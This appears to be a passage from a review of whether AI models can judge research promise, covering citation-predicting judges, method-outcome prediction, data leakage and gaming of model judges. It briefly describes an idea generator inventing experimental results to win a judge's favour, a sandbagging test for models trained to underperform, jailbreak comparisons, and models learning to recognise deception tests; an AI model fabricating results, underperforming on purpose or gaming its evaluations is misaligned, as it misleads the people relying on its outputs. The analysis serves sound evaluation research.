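A fellowship could test the exercises without waiting years for results. It would randomly assign half its fellows to rate ideas and predict their mentors' answers every week, while the other half spent the same time in ordinary meetings with their mentors. At the end, all the fellows would read descriptions of experiments that nobody had run yet, estimate the probability of each result, and choose the experiments they thought most worth running. The organisers would then run every experiment described. About 126 fellows, roughly one MATS cohort, would be enough to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation in forecasting accuracy.

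The fellows should also predict how a panel of mentors, including some from outside the program, would rate each experiment. If the exercises improve fellows' predictions of their own mentors' ratings but not of outside mentors' ratings or the experiments' results, they teach imitation. Fellows have learned something about research if they also get better at predicting results. The fellowship would have to compare the two groups' projects again several years later to find out whether the fellows also choose more important problems.

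## AI models as judges of research promise

A language model can score thousands of research ideas in the hour a mentor takes to rate about ten, and at very little cost. A reliable model could therefore give learners constant practice and funders an extra opinion. Baig and colleagues collected safety proposals on which the best model matched human preferences only 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Other tests check models' judgments against how often a paper was later cited, which method worked, or what researchers went on to publish.

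### Learning to predict citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained one model to predict citations and a second to propose ideas that the first would rate highly. They started with 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv through 2024 and paired papers from the same narrow subject and about the same date. They kept a pair if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, more than four-fifths of them in physics.

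The first model, the judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. It judges each pair eight times, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The second model reads a recent paper and proposes eight follow-up ideas. The judge compares each idea with all the others, and training reinforces the ideas that win most often.

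| Test of the judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers through 2024, all fields (1,000 pairs) | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, all fields (904 pairs) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology preprints, after training on all arXiv fields (160 pairs) | 65.0% | 70.6% |

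*Accuracy of the larger of two main judges, from Tong and colleagues. An answer counts only if the model picks the same, correct paper in both orders, so tossing a coin each time would score 25%.*

The trained model did almost as well on later papers, and some of its skill carried over to new fields. But GPT-5.4, a much larger general model, scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, so the training seems mainly to have helped a small model catch up with a larger one.

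The test pairs were also easier than most choices a funder faces. In the first test, the two papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations, and the less cited one had at most half as many as the other. If a judge's ratings correlated 0.5 with citations and both followed bell curves, the judge would pick the more cited paper in about 67% of random pairs, but in about 79% of pairs whose citations were two standard deviations apart.

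TastyBench, a small test from December 2025, had a much less encouraging result: AI models' rankings of research ideas did little better than chance at predicting how quickly the papers gained citations. The test used 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, all with at least 20 citations. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea and left out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared the ideas in pairs, and their choices were used to build the rankings. Giving the models longer summaries of the methods didn't help much.

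Lack of special training can't fully explain the difference, since the untrained model in the table scored about 70%. The TastyBench papers were harder to tell apart because they were on one topic and had all attracted some attention. With only 38 papers, the test would also miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time.

The models in the two tests also had different information. Abstracts usually report results, and Tong and colleagues left those results in. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the full introductions and methods sections of the TastyBench papers, which often discuss results, its ranking correlated with the real one at about 0.53. A funder reading a proposal is closer to the first TastyBench condition, because the project has no results yet. It is unclear how well people would do on the same task, and a reader of *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, the post that introduced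 TastyBench, suggested measuring that first.

#### A reviewer trained on citations

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, trained a model to write reviews whose ratings match later citations. It first learned to imitate human reviews of 16,861 papers. Then it rated accepted papers and earned a reward that depended on their citations:

reward = 10 - 1.8 × |rating - target|, where the target is citations/5, up to a maximum of 10

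Rasool and colleagues tested an AI model that earned four extra points for giving a paper with over 150 citations a rating of 7 or more. They used 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.612 with citations. Among the 1,000 most cited of these papers, the correlation was 0.776, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers.

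The human figure is hard to reconcile with the averages that Rasool and colleagues report. Human reviewers gave the most cited tenth of those 1,000 papers an average of 5.32 and the least cited tenth 5.06, with no steady trend in between. If the papers' average ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, which is typical at conferences, these averages would imply a correlation of about 0.05. Rasool and colleagues also report 0.79 for a random slice of the 2,365 papers, although it should give roughly the same result as the whole group.

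Even if the figures are right, learning from citations may have added little. On 218 papers that first appeared after the base model's training data ended, the finished model had a correlation of 0.651, compared with 0.601 for the version trained only to imitate reviewers. Like the formulas that outperformed the clinicians they were modeled on, a model may predict better than reviewers by applying their shared standards more consistently.

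### Predicting which method works

An experiment can show directly whether one method beats another, whereas citations depend on readers. Wen and colleagues collected pairs of ideas that a published paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, and asked models which idea had won on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for earlier papers. The trained model was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the training.

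Wen and colleagues describe 52% as no better than guessing. That slightly understates the untrained model's performance, because they counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. The model must have been right on at least 52% of the pairs it answered consistently.

On the 45 difficult pairs that experts also judged, the trained system scored 64.4%, while the experts' majority vote scored 48.9%. The best expert on each topic, picked with knowledge of the answers, averaged 60%. The system beat the majority vote by seven pairs, which could be luck. The evidence that a model can learn this task is much stronger than the evidence that it beats experts.

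Wen and colleagues found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, which suggests it wasn't just picking each paper's own method. That shortcut would score well on published comparisons, because authors seldom publish a new method that loses. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring ideas for more specialised tasks. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when a shortcut favoured the winning idea and 69% when it didn't, so it seems to rely partly on such features.

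The test closest to a real decision used ideas from the study in which Si and colleagues had researchers carry out proposals. The results were unpublished at the time. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

In a similar study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model that reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Their main test used ideas from the same years as the training ideas, so it doesn't show how well the model would predict next year's results. However, they report some success on newer papers from other fields.

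#### Forecasts and choices by newer models

Kanke had AI models released in 2026 estimate the probability that small experiments they had proposed would pass thresholds the models had set. Some of the experiments repeated earlier work. The models' Brier score was 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always forecasting the success rate on the other papers. Averaging the forecasts of six models that hadn't designed the experiments improved the score to 0.179. A funder could therefore get useful forecasts of small, well-specified experiments, though Kanke had no human forecasts for comparison.

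Predictions can also help decide which experiments to run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave an AI research agent a model that picks the most promising candidates. The agent's average score on a set of machine learning tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments. The second result supports Ethan Perez's advice to try an idea briefly before committing to it.

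Models have recently improved quickly at running a series of experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much compute a model needs to match the best human expert's score on a fixed problem. A model that needs half as much compute counts as having twice the "experimental taste". They estimate that this measure has doubled every three months since December 2025, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 5 months. Results from 2025 models, including those on TastyBench, may therefore be out of date. But TasteVal has only eight tasks, and because it gives the model the problem, it doesn't test whether a model can tell which problems matter.

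*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) distinguishes predicting an outcome from choosing the next step in a particular project. A good forecaster might still choose poorly, because the most informative step may be one whose result is uncertain.

### Anticipating what researchers publish

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, scored ideas by whether they resembled later papers. A language model wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half after reading earlier papers and half from the topic's name alone. Jiang searched 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025 for close matches to each idea and gave each matching paper a value:

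value = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if the paper appeared at a top conference

An idea's HindSight score is the value of its best match, or zero if it has none. Ideas written after reading averaged 0.297 and the others 0.119. Another language model rated the ideas' overall quality from 1 to 10 and gave the two groups almost identical averages of 7.44 and 7.40. Among the ideas written after reading, those it rated more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (ρ = -0.29).

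The HindSight score measures impact less well than its formula suggests. The median idea written after reading scored 0.403, which must be 0.4 for a conference paper plus 0.003 for citations. Citations add so little because they are scaled against the most cited paper in the pool. An idea therefore scores well mainly by resembling at least one paper from a top conference, which is easier on a crowded topic.

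The negative correlation with novelty is also partly a result of the method. An unusual idea will resemble fewer papers, so a judge who recognised novelty perfectly might show the same pattern. Still, Jiang's examples reveal a weakness in the model judge. It gave 8 out of 10 to a vague game-theory framework for aligning groups of AI systems, which matched no paper, and a lower score to a specific plan for making image generators more efficient, which did match one.

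Jiang acknowledges that the measure penalises good ideas that nobody has pursued. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) looked at such ideas directly in a larger study, *IdeaTaste*. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on papers published through 2025, then compared the proposals with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. They often addressed the same problems but seldom proposed the same specific approaches. Experts who didn't know where the ideas came from gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no paper. This suggests that most of those proposals were weak rather than overlooked, although the experts' ratings were also early judgments.

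### Has the model already seen the outcome?

As with MIRAI, a model's training data may include later discussions of the papers it judges, an advantage it would not have with a new proposal. HindSight has this problem because Jiang's model had training data up to December 2023, six months after the earliest papers it was supposed to anticipate. Jiang treats that gap as a safety margin, but the training data would have to end before the papers appeared for it to be one. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so the leak affects the comparison between them less than it affects their scores.

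Tong and colleagues tested their trained judge on 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after its base model was released. It was right 81.4% of the time, close to its accuracy on papers from earlier that year, so memory can't explain most of its success. Zhong and colleagues found that models trained before 2026 matched more ideas from that year's papers than newer models that could have seen those papers. The newer models differ in other ways, but exposure gave them no large advantage.

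Testing directly whether a model has memorised a paper is difficult. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* reported that some models had memorised the safety papers in its test. A commenter pointed out that one of these models was released in October 2025, two months before the paper it had supposedly memorised.

Search tools can also leak outcomes. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), models' judgments usually matched an index of papers' innovativeness better when the models had tools for looking up publication data. Such tools may help assess published work, but an untried proposal has no publication data to look up.

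Some methods deliberately use later evidence, but only during training. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) have one model use project outcomes to write general rules for a second model, which receives only the proposals. They reject any rule that reveals an outcome. This keeps outcomes out of the rules, but it can't remove information about them that the second model already has. A funder could avoid this problem by saving a model's scores for new proposals and comparing them with the outcomes years later.

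### Does it only recognise popular topics?

A judge can do well at predicting citations by knowing what is popular. Tong and colleagues reduced this advantage by pairing papers on the same subject from the same period. They also tested 541 pairs of papers from the same computer science professor and 245 pairs with similar titles and abstracts. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in these tests, so the judge had learned more than which broad fields or famous authors attract citations.

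Two papers with similar abstracts can differ in how fashionable they are. In one example, the judge correctly picked a paper on a training algorithm over one on synthetic data, partly on the grounds that algorithms would stay relevant for longer. Such reasoning is useful for predicting citations, but a safety funder who followed these predictions across its whole budget could end up paying for work that companies would do anyway and neglecting problems that few researchers work on.

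Models may prefer obvious ideas even when they aren't asked about citations. When Kanke had models rank experiments they hadn't proposed, the models' first choices were less likely than random picks to be non-obvious experiments that went beyond the original paper. Other models judged which experiments were obvious, so this evidence is only suggestive. A funder could limit the harm by setting each topic's budget first, then using a model only to compare proposals within a topic.

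### When people write for the judge

A score that works on ordinary proposals may stop working once people or models try to raise it. Using the score to choose among existing ideas is fairly safe. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.33 with quality and both follow bell curves, the top-scoring idea out of ten will be about 0.5 standard deviations better than average, and the top-scoring idea out of 1,000 about 1.1. Training a model to write high-scoring ideas is riskier, because the model may learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

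This may have happened with the idea generator that Tong and colleagues trained. Three other language models rated its ideas above those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. But when they trained the generator against a judge with no citation training, it still won 73% of comparisons. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against a model judge, whether or not that judge had been trained on citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the three evaluating models were asked to predict which would get more citations, the same task the judge was trained on.

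In one published example, the generator wrote its idea as the abstract of a finished paper, with favourable results from experiments that nobody had run. One evaluator listed "better-branded" among its reasons for preferring the idea. The untrained generator also invented results, so training didn't cause this, but the evaluation didn't penalise it.

Agreement among several models is weak evidence that their judgments are sound, because their ratings may resemble each other more than they resemble people's. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three language models and two PhD students each rated the same 2,000 ideas, and the team trained a separate judge on each set of ratings. The judge trained on one student's ratings ranked pairs of ideas the same way as the other student 75% of the time. The judge trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings agreed with that second student only 46% of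 the time, but with Gemini 3.7 Flash 91% of the time.

Gu and colleagues then trained idea generators to score well with these judges. To make the scores harder to game, another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the judge scored it, and the generator lost points for unsupported claims, repeated work, impractical plans and excessive length. The two students preferred the resulting ideas to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 comparisons, which is promising but could be due to chance.

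A more precise proposal is also harder to inflate. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) require each idea to come with the observation that would disprove it. For the sandbagging test described earlier, an applicant might state that the test has failed if it detects fewer than 70% of models trained to underperform. A judge can then assess a definite claim that someone can later check.

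Human applicants, too, can revise a plan until it scores well if they know which model a fellowship uses. The fellowship could keep its instructions to the model private, but applicants might still guess what kinds of wording raise scores. A better safeguard would be to have people score a random sample of applications in each round without seeing the model's scores. If the two sets of scores agreed less over time, the fellowship should stop relying on the model.

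### Outcomes closer to safety

Under most of these tests, a safety paper would count as successful if people cited it, liked it or published something similar. Wen and colleagues' data come closer to a safety outcome, because they include pairs of jailbreaking methods compared by how often each one gets past a model's defences. Reporting the system's accuracy on those pairs separately would be an easy first test.

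*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, could provide the outcomes for a better test of whether AI models can judge research promise. They had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They measured the results on public safety benchmarks and checked that the trained models kept most of their general ability. The results show which methods worked on those benchmarks, but not whether anyone could have picked them in advance.

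Before each training run, organisers could ask several models and safety researchers which of two proposed methods would reduce a given failure more. They would then run both methods regardless of the answers, so that the results didn't cover only the favourites. Some of the benchmarks should be ones that the system proposing the methods had never seen, because a method can lower measured deception by teaching a model to recognise the test. An experiment with 200 independent pairs would have about a four in five chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing.
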